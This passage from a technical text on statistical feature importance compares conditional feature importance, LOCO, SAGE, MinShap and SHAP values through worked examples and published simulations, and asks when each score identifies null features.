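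For relevant features, a wrong sampler changes the score even when the model is perfect. If the sampler ignores the correlation in PROXY, $X_1$ scores 2 instead of 1.28.

### Double robustness

CFI gives a null feature a score of zero if either the sampler is correct or the model doesn't use the feature. In the second case, replacing the feature's value doesn't change the predictions, however poor the sampler is. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this double robustness, a term from causal statistics for methods that need only one of two estimates to be correct. LOCO lacks this property because it gives a null feature a score of zero only if the errors of its two models cancel.

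The condition on the model is stronger than accurate prediction. In TWO-BLOCK, the averaging rule is optimal but uses both null features, so a sampler that does not account for their dependence gives each a CFI equal to its PFI of 0.125. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore assume that the model's predictions stop changing with null features as the training data grow. They argue that penalised regressions, forests and several other methods meet this assumption under standard conditions. The theorem does not cover relevant features, and a relevant feature that the model does not use will also score zero.

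For a linear model with normally distributed features, the two safeguards multiply. The CFI of a null feature, averaged over training samples, is approximately

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_j^2\big] \times (\text{mean squared error of the regression for } X_j),$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the estimated coefficient, whose true value is zero. Both factors shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the average error shrinks like $1/n^2$, compared to $1/n$ for LOCO. With ten times as much data, it falls a hundredfold for CFI and tenfold for LOCO. The rate for CFI assumes separate training samples for the two regressions. In any single pair of training samples, a further error of order $n^{-3/2}$ remains, which only averages out over many of them.

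Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared the methods in simulations. In a linear design with 20 correlated features and only 50 training cases, CFI had less error than LOCO for a null feature and similar error for a relevant one. In a nonlinear design with 50 features, they used a combination of forests, boosting and other methods to predict the target, and a penalised linear regression to redraw features. For null features, LOCO scores varied more than CFI scores. CFI was also much faster with complex models, because it did not require retraining the model for every feature. But the features in these designs were normally distributed, so linear regression was the right way to redraw them. The simulations therefore favour CFI over LOCO most clearly where features have simple relations to one another and a complicated relation to the target.

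The nonlinear simulation also included PFI, which is equivalent to CFI with a sampler that ignores all dependence. As in the simulations described earlier, PFI gave null features almost no importance.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also used five real datasets, on breast cancer, red wine, white wine, diabetes and Californian house prices. As with the bicycle data, they added an artificial null feature to each dataset and varied its correlation with the original features. The null feature's CFI stayed at or near zero for every model and every correlation. Its PFI did too, except with neural networks at high correlations. In those cases the network had not learned to ignore the null feature, and CFI's conditional sampler prevented a false discovery.

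However, the artificial feature was easy to sample because it was a function of the other features plus independent noise, as the residual method assumes. The experiments provide little evidence about networks that rely on a categorical feature or on one whose spread varies with the other features. In such networks, both safeguards can fail together, and a non-zero CFI no longer proves that the feature carries information of its own.

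## Shapley importance with conditional averaging

When two features carry the same information, LOCO gives both a score of zero, and the pair's joint score doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them. Shapley methods divide it by averaging what a feature adds to prediction when it joins each subset of the other features, including the subsets that lack its duplicate.

### Dividing a payoff among players

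Lloyd Shapley proposed the underlying formula in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a joint payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the payoff that the players in a set $S$ earn without the others, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. When player $j$ joins the set, the payoff changes by

$$\Delta_j(S) = v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S).$$

This contribution usually depends on who has already joined. Shapley looked for a division of the total payoff that satisfies four axioms:

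- Efficiency: the shares add up to the payoff of all the players together.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute equally to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who contributes nothing to any set gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the payoffs of two games are added together, so are each player's shares.

Only one formula satisfies all four. With $p$ players, the share of player $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{1}{p}\binom{p-1}{|S|}^{-1} \Delta_j(S).$$

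The weights correspond to players arriving one at a time, with all orders equally likely. A player's share is the average contribution it makes on arrival.

### Features as players

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, treat features as the players and the reduction in expected loss as the payoff. They call their method SAGE, for Shapley additive global importance. To evaluate a trained model $f$ when only the features in $S$ are known, they average its predictions over the values that the missing features could take given the known ones:

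$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right], \qquad v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f_\emptyset)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f_S(X_S))\right].$$

This version is conditional SAGE. Marginal SAGE, which draws the missing features without regard to the known ones, has a different estimand.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define the payoff without a trained model. They compare the best prediction from the features in $S$ with the best constant prediction, so their estimand depends only on the population. The two definitions agree when $f$ is the conditional mean and the loss is squared loss, because averaging $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ over the missing features gives $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$. They also agree when $f$ predicts the true distribution of $Y$ given $X$ and the loss is strictly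 proper. In TWO-BLOCK, all four optimal rules therefore receive the same conditional SAGE scores, although their PFI differs.

Under squared loss, the payoff of an optimal predictor is $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S])$, the variance in $Y$ that the features in $S$ explain. Researchers in sensitivity analysis had already used Shapley's formula to divide this kind of variance among features. Owen proposed this in 2014, and Song and colleagues developed a sampling method for the scores, called Shapley effects, in 2016. Shapley effects divide the variance of a function's output rather than a reduction in loss. Covert and colleagues show that they match conditional SAGE under squared loss if the function is the conditional mean.

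All these scores take a lot of computation because there are so many subsets. The 12 features in the bicycle data have 4,096 subsets, and each needs either its own refitted model or a way to draw the missing features jointly from their conditional distribution. Williamson and Feng refit models on randomly chosen subsets. They prove that the number of sampled subsets only has to grow in proportion to the number of observations for the estimates to converge at the best possible rate, and derive confidence intervals.

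### When the score is zero

With optimal predictors, no contribution $\Delta_j(S)$ can be negative, because a predictor with access to one more feature can always ignore it. The Shapley score is an average of these contributions with positive weights, so it is zero only if every contribution is zero. Under cross-entropy, Covert and colleagues show that each contribution is a conditional mutual information:

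$$\Delta_j(S) = I(Y; X_j \mid X_S).$$

The score is then zero exactly when $X_j$ is independent of the target given every subset of the other features, including the empty set. The same holds for other strictly proper losses if the predictors can represent the true distributions. Under squared loss, a zero score means only that the feature never changes the expected target, whichever other features are known. $X_1$ therefore scores zero under squared loss in the earlier example, where it affects only the spread of $Y$.

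Independence given every subset of the other features is stricter than being null, which requires independence only given all of them. Conditional SAGE is therefore complete for both marginal and conditional dependence. Two features that both score zero can also be removed together without changing the lowest possible loss, because neither adds anything to any subset. This is not guaranteed for null features, since dropping both null features in TWO-BLOCK loses all predictive information.

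A feature can score zero even if it depends on other features, although Reyero Lobo and colleagues write that a zero score requires complete independence from the target and all the other features. In the five-feature simulation by Ewald and colleagues, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are almost identical but unrelated to the target and the other three features, and both have a population score of zero. A feature can even depend on a relevant feature and still score zero. Suppose $X_2$ is standard normal, $Y = |X_2| + e$, and $X_1$ matches the sign of $X_2$ in nine cases out of ten. The sign of $X_2$ is independent of its absolute value, so $X_1$ is independent of $Y$ both with and without conditioning on $X_2$.

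Such exceptions are probably rare in data with many interrelated features. If faithfulness holds and the causal graph contains only the features and the target, a feature scores zero only if no path links it to the target, whichever way the arrows point. If there is a path, the feature becomes informative about the target once we know exactly those features that two of the path's arrows point into. Almost any weather or calendar variable in the bicycle data would have a path to rentals.

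### Leaving one covariate in

In the Shapley average, the contribution to the empty set is the leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI) importance of the feature:

$$\mathrm{LOCI}_j = \Delta_j(\emptyset) = v(\{j\}).$$

Leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI) importance is the fall in expected loss when the best prediction from $X_j$ alone replaces the best constant prediction. A researcher can estimate it by training a model on $X_j$ alone. With optimal predictors, a non-zero LOCI implies that $X_j$ and the target are marginally dependent, and under a strictly proper loss, a LOCI of zero implies that they are marginally independent. Ewald and colleagues note that one could also test marginal dependence directly, without a prediction model, since it involves only two variables.

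LOCO is the feature's contribution when it joins all the others. With two features, LOCI and LOCO are the only contributions, so the Shapley score is their average. For $X_2$ in PROXY, LOCI is the squared correlation, 0.36, and LOCO is zero, so the score is 0.18. For $X_1$ in SUPPRESSOR, the covariance with the target is 0.64, so LOCI is $0.64^2 = 0.4096$. LOCO is also 0.64, and the score is $(0.4096 + 0.64)/2 = 0.5248$.

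| Population and feature | LOCI | LOCO | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROXY, $X_1$ | 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| PROXY, $X_2$ | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 |
| SUPPRESSOR, $X_1$ | 0.4096 | 0.64 | 0.5248 |
| SUPPRESSOR, $X_2$ | 0 | 0.2304 | 0.1152 |
| INTERACTION, each feature | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| TWO-BLOCK, each feature | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

LOCI is zero for exactly the three features that are marginally independent of the target, and LOCO is zero for exactly the three that are null. The Shapley score is never zero in these populations, so it is unsound as a test for either marginal dependence or conditional dependence given all the other features.

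### What a non-zero score establishes

Ewald and colleagues prove that if a model is optimal under squared loss or cross-entropy, a non-zero conditional SAGE score implies that the feature depends on the target given at least one subset of the other features. The score doesn't identify which subset. For example, $X_2$ has similar scores in PROXY and SUPPRESSOR, even though it is informative only without $X_1$ in PROXY and only with $X_1$ in SUPPRESSOR.

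With more than two features, Shapley importance also averages over subsets that contain some but not all of the other features, so a feature can have a positive score even if its LOCI and LOCO are both zero. In the earlier example, $X_1$ and $X_3$ both cause $X_2$, and $X_3$ also causes $Y$. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent standard normal features, $X_2 = X_1 + X_3 + u$ with standard normal noise $u$, and $Y = X_3 + e$. The LOCI and LOCO of $X_1$ are both zero, but adding it to $X_2$ raises the explained variance from $1/3$ to $1/2$. This contribution has a weight of $1/6$ in the Shapley average, so $X_1$ scores $1/36 \approx 0.028$. So if the data scientist finds a small positive score for wind speed, she can't conclude that it predicts rentals on its own or that it adds anything to her other 11 features.

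Even this weak conclusion requires a good model. Ewald and colleagues consider a standard normal feature $X_1$ that is independent of everything else, a standard normal target unrelated to any feature, and a model that predicts $x_1$. Without $X_1$, the averaged prediction is 0 and the expected squared loss is 1; with $X_1$, the loss is 2. Adding $X_1$ to any subset of the other features therefore contributes $-1$, so its conditional SAGE score is $-1$, although $X_1$ is independent of the target given every subset. The CFI of $X_1$ is zero, since CFI is sound for any model.

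Reyero Lobo and colleagues illustrate the problem of false discoveries with two normally distributed features that have a correlation of 0.6, as in PROXY, and a target proportional to one of them. They trained gradient boosting models on 10,000 cases and repeated the experiment 100 times. SAGE gave the other feature a clearly non-zero score. Its population value is also positive, so more data or a better model would not bring the score to zero.

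In the five-feature simulation by Ewald and colleagues, $X_4$ is $X_3$ plus a little noise, and the target is a function of $X_4$ and $X_5$ plus noise. Conditional SAGE selected $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, the features that depend on the target given some subset of the other features. The optimal scores under squared loss, calculated from their equations, are about 0.67 for $X_3$, 0.68 for $X_4$ and 1.67 for $X_5$. The null feature $X_3$ therefore scores almost as high as $X_4$, which appears in the formula for the target.

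### Should correlated features share the credit?

Whether these scores are a mistake depends on what a researcher wants to know. Williamson and Feng recommend Shapley importance because measures like LOCO give near-zero scores to highly correlated features, even when each predicts the target well on its own. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.99, each has a LOCO of about 0.02 but a Shapley score of 1.99. The LOCO scores would mislead a hospital choosing which of two equivalent blood tests to buy into thinking that both are nearly useless.

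Reyero Lobo and colleagues make a similar concession about house prices. Floor area and number of rooms carry overlapping information, so discounting the importance of both is sensible when a researcher wants to know what each contributes uniquely. The discount may be undesirable when the researcher only wants to find useful predictors.

An experiment by Covert and colleagues shows that LOCO can fail to identify useful sets of features. They drew thousands of random feature subsets, retrained a model on each, and checked whether subsets with higher total importance gave better predictions. On breast cancer data with 50 genes, the correlation between total importance and performance was $-0.04$ for LOCO, 0.87 for the performance of single-feature models, and 0.86 for SAGE. On a bicycle dataset with more samples but only 12 features, it was above 0.95 for all three. The experiment supports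 giving credit to redundant features, but it doesn't show that averaging over all subsets is better than looking at features one at a time. It also doesn't directly test conditional averaging, because the SAGE scores came from marginal sampling.

Verdinelli and Wasserman object that the size of a Shapley score has no direct meaning. As Reyero Lobo and colleagues summarise the argument, the weighting is too complicated for a researcher to link the score to anything tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance. In SUPPRESSOR, for example, $X_1$ scores 0.5248. $X_1$ alone explains a variance of 0.4096, and dropping it from the full model loses 0.64, so no choice a researcher might make about $X_1$ gains or loses exactly 0.5248.

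Covert and colleagues point out that if one estimates a set's payoff by adding up its members' scores, Shapley scores give the best approximation in a weighted least-squares sense. The approximation is exact for the full set but can be poor for smaller ones. In INTERACTION, it assigns a payoff of 0.5 to either feature alone, when the true payoff is zero. In TWO-BLOCK, it assigns 0.125 to a single feature that alone explains the full 0.25.

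Sharing credit also makes rankings depend on how many versions of a feature the dataset contains. Let $Y = X_1 + 0.7X_2 + e$ with independent standard normal features. Then $X_1$ scores 1 and $X_2$ scores 0.49. If the dataset also contains an exact copy of $X_1$, the original and the copy score 0.5 each. With two copies, all three score 0.33 and rank below $X_2$, although the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ has not changed.

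A null feature can also outrank a relevant one. Suppose we add an independent standard normal feature $X_3$ to PROXY and change the target to $Y = X_1 + 0.4X_3 + e$. The score of $X_3$ is 0.16, lower than the 0.18 for the null feature $X_2$. A researcher who keeps the two highest-ranked features would keep $X_2$ instead of $X_3$ and lose accuracy.

### Replacing the average with the minimum

Zheng and Raskutti want to use Shapley contributions to find null features. Their method, MinShap, replaces the average with the minimum:

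$$\mathrm{MinShap}_j = \min_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \Delta_j(S).$$

One example is a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the target. Each step adds independent noise with variance 1. Only $X_3$ is non-null, but the Shapley scores of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are $2/6$, $5/6$ and $11/6$. Their minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap correctly identifies $X_3$ as the only non-null feature in this example.

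Their theorem requires a condition that they call null monotonicity. If $X_j$ adds nothing to a set $S$, it must also add nothing to any larger set $T$:

$$\Delta_j(S) = 0 \text{ and } S \subseteq T \quad \Rightarrow \quad \Delta_j(T) = 0.$$

Under this condition, MinShap is zero exactly when LOCO is zero. If LOCO is zero, the minimum contribution is zero, because LOCO is one of the contributions. Conversely, if the minimum is zero, then some set $S$ has $\Delta_j(S) = 0$. By null monotonicity, the contribution to the full set of other features, which is LOCO, is then also zero.

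Only the converse requires null monotonicity. With optimal predictors, MinShap therefore always gives null features a score of zero, but it may also give zero to relevant features when null monotonicity fails. It fails in SUPPRESSOR because $X_2$ adds nothing on its own but adds 0.2304 once $X_1$ is known, so the minimum for $X_2$ is zero although $X_2$ is not null. In INTERACTION, the minimum is zero for both features, and a researcher who relied on it would discard everything that predicts the target.

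Zheng and Raskutti derive the condition from the graph assumptions discussed earlier, including faithfulness, which SUPPRESSOR and INTERACTION violate. Under those assumptions, independence given one subset of features need not hold given every larger subset, but the theorem only requires it to hold given the full set. That follows if the graph leaves out no common causes.

Under squared loss, however, faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose $Y = X_1X_2 + e$ with independent standard normal features. Knowing $X_1$ alone does not change the expected value of $Y$, but it changes the variance, since the product varies more when $X_1$ is far from zero. $X_1$ is therefore marginally dependent on $Y$, as faithfulness requires. But knowing the variance does not improve predictions under squared loss, so the contribution of $X_1$ to the empty set is zero, and so is the minimum.

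Raskutti and colleagues show the effect in simulations with 18 features, 12 of which were pure noise. When the target was a sum of products of independent normal features, or of signs as in INTERACTION, MinShap gave every feature a score of zero. It did the same when each relevant feature had a close but irrelevant proxy. The true contributions in that design were small but positive, but taking the minimum of many noisy estimates reduced the scores to zero. On chains like the one above, MinShap gave the intermediate features no importance, and SAGE did worse than all the other methods.

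### Does the minimum improve on LOCO?

With unlimited data and optimal predictors, MinShap has no advantage over LOCO for finding null features, because it is zero wherever LOCO is zero and may also be zero for other features. It may help in estimation, however. An imperfect refit can give a null feature a positive LOCO by accident, but MinShap selects a feature only if it appears useful in every sampled order.

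Zheng and Raskutti sample random orders rather than search all subsets. If $k$ relevant features together make $X_j$ redundant, a random order places $X_j$ after all of them with probability $1/(k+1)$. With eight such features and 50 orders, at least one order does this with probability $1 - (8/9)^{50}$, or about 99.7%.

They tested the method on four designs with 20 normally distributed features and 3,000 cases, using gradient boosting and 100 simulations per design. They report that MinShap selected features more accurately than LOCO and limited false discoveries better. They also measured stability with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features selected in both of two simulations by the number selected in at least one. A value of 1 means the method always selects the same features. For a stronger comparison, they combined LOCO with stability selection, which repeats the selection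 on random halves of the data. They kept the features chosen in at least 80% of the repeats.

| Design | MinShap | LOCO | LOCO with stability selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear effects and products | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear effects | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Products switched on by another feature | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Logistic curve | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Zheng and Raskutti report that stability selection removes most of LOCO's disadvantage and makes it about as accurate as MinShap in three of the designs, though MinShap remains considerably faster. With neural networks and a smaller sample, MinShap's stability fell to 0.57 in the design with switched products, compared to 0.94 for LOCO, but LOCO selected many irrelevant features in that design.

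These designs also favour the minimum. In the table's two designs with products of features, every feature in a product also changes the expected target on its own, because it either is correlated with its partner or has a separate effect. Neither design contains a product like the one in INTERACTION.

On real data, MinShap selected fewer features. With gradient boosting on 1,599 red wines, MinShap and LOCO most often selected the same four chemical measurements, but MinShap's selection was more stable across five training samples, with a stability index of 1.00 compared to 0.69 for LOCO. With random forests on house values in 20,640 Californian districts, MinShap kept only latitude, longitude and median income, and the mean squared error on held-out data was 0.346. LOCO kept seven of the eight features and had an error of 0.320. The standard errors were below 0.008, so some of the features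 MinShap discarded probably carried information about house values.

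## Shapley importance with independent sampling, and SHAP values

The conditional distributions that conditional SAGE requires are hard to estimate, so Covert and colleagues also proposed a cheaper version, marginal SAGE, which draws the missing features without regard to the known ones. If only the features in $S$ are known, the model's prediction becomes

$$f_S^m(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{-S})\right],$$

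where the missing features $X_{-S}$ come from their own joint distribution. In the bicycle data, if only the temperature is known, we combine one day's temperature with the other 11 features of randomly chosen days and average the forest's predictions. The rest of the calculation is the same as before. The payoff $v^m(S)$ is the fall in expected loss when $f_S^m$ replaces the average prediction, and marginal SAGE is the Shapley average of the contributions $v^m(S \cup \{j\}) - v^m(S)$. The two versions agree when the features are independent of one another.

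### What a score of zero implies

A feature that the model ignores always has a marginal SAGE of zero, since knowing its value never changes a prediction. Ewald and colleagues give no guidance on what the score implies about the population and leave the question to future work. Reyero Lobo and colleagues claim, with a four-step proof, that the score is zero for null features and only for them if the predictor is optimal and the noise is additive (or the target is binary and meets a similar condition).

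1. If $X_j$ is null, the optimal predictor $m$ does not depend on $x_j$.
2. The averaged prediction is then the same whether or not $x_j$ is known, so $m_{S \cup \{j\}}^m = m_S^m$ for every subset $S$ of the other features.
3. Equal predictions have equal losses, so every contribution of $X_j$ is zero.
4. The Shapley average of these contributions is therefore zero.

This proves only that null features score zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assert the converse without an argument, and it is false.

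For conditional SAGE, a zero average implies that every contribution is zero, because an optimal predictor's contributions cannot be negative. Marginal contributions can be negative, since $m_S^m$ need not be the best prediction from the features in $S$. Under squared loss, the contribution to the full set of other features is still informative. It equals

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(m(X) - m_{-j}^m(X_{-j})\right)^2\right],$$

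which is zero only if $X_j$ does not affect the expected target once the other features are known. But a relevant feature can make a positive contribution here and negative ones to smaller subsets, and these can cancel.

Step 1 needs another condition. In TWO-BLOCK, the rule that predicts 1 when $x_1 > 1.5$ is optimal, and it gives $X_1$ a marginal SAGE of 0.25 although $X_1$ is null. $X_2$ scores zero under this rule, and the rule that uses only $x_2$ reverses the scores. If we average the two rules, both features score 0.125. As with permutation importance, the problem disappears if every combination of feature values has positive density and the optimal predictor is continuous.

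### Coefficient times covariance

Linear models show how the cancellation works. Let the optimal predictor be $m(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_k$, and measure every feature from its mean. Averaging out a missing feature then removes its term from the sum, however strongly the features are correlated. When $X_j$ joins the features in $S$, the prediction changes by $\beta_jX_j$, and the expected squared loss falls by

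$$2\beta_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y) - \beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j) - 2\sum_{k \in S}\beta_j\beta_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k).$$

In a random order, each other feature comes before $X_j$ half the time. On average, the last term is therefore $\sum_{k \neq j}\beta_j\beta_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k)$. Together with the variance term, it adds up to $\beta_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, m(X))$. This equals $\beta_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y)$, because the errors of an optimal predictor are uncorrelated with the features. Subtracting it from $2\beta_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y)$ leaves

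$$\mathrm{mSAGE}_j = \beta_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y).$$

The score is zero if either the coefficient is zero or the feature is uncorrelated with the target. In SUPPRESSOR, $X_2$ has a coefficient of $-0.6$ and no correlation with $Y$, so its marginal SAGE is zero even though $X_2$ is not null.

| Population and feature | Contribution when it joins first | Contribution when it joins second | Marginal SAGE |
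|---|---|---|---|
| PROXY, $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PROXY, $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SUPPRESSOR, $X_1$ | 0.28 | 1 | 0.64 |
| SUPPRESSOR, $X_2$ | $-0.36$ | 0.36 | 0 |
| INTERACTION, each feature | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

When $X_2$ joins first in SUPPRESSOR, the prediction is $-0.6x_2$. $X_2$ alone carries no information about the target, so this prediction only adds error, with a variance of 0.36. When $X_2$ joins second, the same term removes noise from $X_1$ and lowers the loss by 0.36.

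A relevant feature can have a negative score. With the same two features and the target $Y = X_1 + \beta X_2 + e$, the score of $X_2$ is $\beta(\beta + 0.6)$. The score is zero in PROXY, where $\beta = 0$, and in SUPPRESSOR, where $\beta = -0.6$. Between these values it is negative, with a minimum of $-0.09$ at $\beta = -0.3$. The model is optimal for every $\beta$, so a negative score does not prove that the model has misused the feature.

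Statisticians knew this formula long before SAGE. In 1960, Hoffman proposed splitting a regression's explained variance among its features by multiplying each feature's standardised coefficient by its correlation with the target, and Pratt defended the method in 1987. This product, often called Pratt's measure, equals $\beta_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y)$ divided by the variance of the target. According to *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010), most authors discourage its use because it can be negative and its connection with the prediction equation is unclear. The derivation above supplies a connection by removing terms from the prediction equation to obtain the product, but it does not make negative scores easier to interpret.

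Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), lists four criteria for dividing explained variance:

- The shares add up to the explained variance.
- No share is negative.
- A feature with a coefficient of zero gets nothing.
- A feature with a non-zero coefficient gets something.

Pratt's measure satisfies only the first and third criteria, and Grömping rejects it because she considers the second indispensable. An average of explained variance over all orders of the features, which corresponds to conditional SAGE when the features are jointly normal, violates only the third. Feldman met all four criteria for linear models by weighting the orders unequally, depending on the data. With his weights, $X_1$ and $X_2$ get 1 and 0 in PROXY, and about 0.47 and 0.17 in SUPPRESSOR. A Shapley-like average can therefore separate null features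 from the rest in linear regression, but not with Shapley's equal weights.

The main simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues could not have revealed the problem with marginal SAGE. They used ten normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours, and the target $X_0 + 2X_1 - X_4^2 + X_7X_8$. The irrelevant feature they plotted correctly received a marginal SAGE score of zero. But testing whether a zero score implies irrelevance would require a relevant feature whose contributions cancel. In this simulation, $X_0$ and $X_1$ have positive coefficients and are positively correlated, so their population scores are 2.2 and 5.2.

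Despite these failures, when the optimal predictor is linear and every combination of feature values is possible, a non-zero score implies that the coefficient and the covariance are both non-zero. The feature then depends on the target both on its own and given the other features. This does not extend to nonlinear models. For example, in INTERACTION, each feature scores 0.5 although neither is associated with the target on its own.

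### The single-feature version

A researcher can avoid averaging over subsets by using only the payoff of a single feature, $v^m(\{j\})$, which is in the "joins first" column of the table above. INTERACTION is a counterexample to the claim by Reyero Lobo and colleagues that this payoff, too, is zero only for null features. The model's prediction is $x_1x_2$, and averaging over $X_2$ gives zero whatever $x_1$ is, so both features have a payoff of zero although neither is null.

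Ewald and colleagues connect this payoff with marginal association instead. They prove that if $X_j$ is independent of the other features and the model is optimal under squared loss or cross-entropy, a non-zero payoff implies that $X_j$ and the target are marginally dependent. Under cross-entropy, a payoff of zero also implies that they are marginally independent. These results are correct, but under the independence assumption the payoff equals LOCI, which doesn't need that assumption and requires only a model with one feature. In SUPPRESSOR, where the assumption fails, $X_2$ has a payoff of $-0.36$ even though it is marginally independent of the target.

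Nearly duplicated features can cause the same problem in fitted models. In the five-feature simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the regression contained the spurious term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. If only $x_1$ is known, the $x_2$ part no longer cancels the $x_1$ part, and the squared error rises by about $0.36^2 \approx 0.13$, so both features received negative payoffs. In the full marginal SAGE score, an equal gain when the second of the two features joins would offset this loss. Ewald and colleagues still found the full scores for this regression inconclusive, with most features negative. For the random forest, marginal and conditional SAGE gave similar results.

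### SHAP values and their average size

SAGE divides a reduction in loss among the features, while SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a single prediction. For a case with feature values $x$, let $f_S(x)$ be the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. One can average out the features outside $S$ either conditionally or marginally. The SHAP value $\phi_j(x)$ is the Shapley average of the changes $f_{S \cup \{j\}}(x) - f_S(x)$. For one day in the bicycle data, the SHAP values of the 12 features add up to the forest's prediction for that day minus its average prediction.

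Researchers who want one score per feature usually average the absolute SHAP values over many cases. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) collects examples from the scientific literature. In one, a study of pollutant removal in wastewater treatment plants, Wang and colleagues used this average to pick 4 of 32 features to examine more closely.

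The calculation of SHAP values does not use the target $Y$. If $Y = X_1 + e$, the models $x_1$ and $-x_1$ have the same mean absolute SHAP values, although the first is optimal and the second has the wrong sign. Suppose an overfitted model contains the term $0.5x_1$, where $X_1$ is standard normal noise, independent of all other variables. On new data, $X_1$ has an expected permutation importance of zero and a marginal SAGE of $-0.25$, but a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.40. A SHAP score can therefore describe the population only to the extent that the model does.

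Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, define the mean absolute SHAP value as a population quantity by replacing the trained model with $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. They use marginal averaging and assume that recombining the features creates no combinations outside the population, which excludes TWO-BLOCK. They also assume a limit on how much more common rare combinations become after recombination. For two jointly normal features, this assumption, which they call mild, holds only if the correlation is below 0.5 in absolute value. PROXY and SUPPRESSOR both violate it because each has a feature correlation of 0.6. The population quantity still exists in these cases, but the paper's guarantees for estimating it do not apply.

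With marginal averaging, a linear model has SHAP values $\phi_j(x) = \beta_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. Their mean square is $\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, which is half the feature's permutation importance in an optimal linear model. For a standard normal feature, their mean absolute value is about $0.80\,|\beta_j|$. The optimal predictors in the four populations have the following mean absolute SHAP values.

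| Population and feature | Null? | Marginal averaging | Conditional averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROXY, $X_1$ | no | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| PROXY, $X_2$ | yes | 0 | 0.24 |
| SUPPRESSOR, $X_1$ | no | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| SUPPRESSOR, $X_2$ | no | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| INTERACTION, each feature | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TWO-BLOCK, each feature | yes | 0 to 0.50, depending on the rule | 0.25 |

With marginal averaging, the score identifies the null feature in PROXY. Unlike marginal SAGE, it also detects $X_2$ in SUPPRESSOR, because it averages the absolute values of changes in the prediction over cases, so positive and negative changes can't cancel.

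### Conditional or marginal averaging?

Both ways of averaging are older than SHAP. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) trace marginal averaging to a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and conditional averaging to a 2014 paper by the same two researchers and to Lundberg and Lee. Marginal averaging has since become dominant, and Whitehouse and colleagues report that the most widely used software relies on it. It is easier to compute, and researchers have also argued that it is the better definition.

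Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argued that conditional averaging can credit features that the model never uses. In PROXY, the optimal model is $x_1$. If $x_1$ is missing, conditional averaging predicts it from $x_2$ as $0.6x_2$, and $X_2$ gets a SHAP value of $0.3x_2$. This misleads anyone who wants to know how the model computes its output, because changing $x_2$ would not change the prediction.

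According to Whitehouse and colleagues, Janzing and colleagues (2020) argued on causal grounds that marginal averaging gives the expected output when someone sets the known inputs to chosen values without affecting the others. Conditional averaging instead treats the known values as observations from which one can infer the missing ones. Lundberg and colleagues later adopted marginal averaging because of this causal interpretation. However, the intervention is on the model's inputs, so we cannot infer from it alone what would happen if someone changed the corresponding quantities in the world.

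The argument for conditional averaging is that marginal averaging requires predictions for combinations of values that may never occur, and even an optimal model's predictions for those combinations can be arbitrary. In TWO-BLOCK, the marginal scores depend on which optimal rule we use, while the conditional scores are always 0.25.

Chen and colleagues argued that the choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on the application. They recommended marginal averaging when an explanation should be true to the model, such as when explaining a loan rejection to the applicant, and conditional averaging when it should be true to the data, such as in cancer biology. Conditional averaging can give credit to a gene that the lasso dropped.

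This credit is weaker evidence about the data than the phrase "true to the data" suggests. Conditional SHAP values depend on the model and on the relations among the features, but not on the target. If a researcher fits the model $x_1$ in both PROXY and SUPPRESSOR, $X_2$ has a SHAP value of $0.3x_2$ in both, even though $X_2$ belongs in the model only in SUPPRESSOR. In SUPPRESSOR, $X_2$ isn't even associated with the target on its own. Conditional averaging therefore gives the biologists a list of genes related to those in the model. These genes may be worth testing, but the list doesn't show which of them carry information about the drug response.

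Marginal averaging is better for finding null features if the model is close to optimal and all combinations of feature values are possible. This reverses the usual association of marginal averaging with the model and conditional averaging with the data.

### When a SHAP average of zero is misleading

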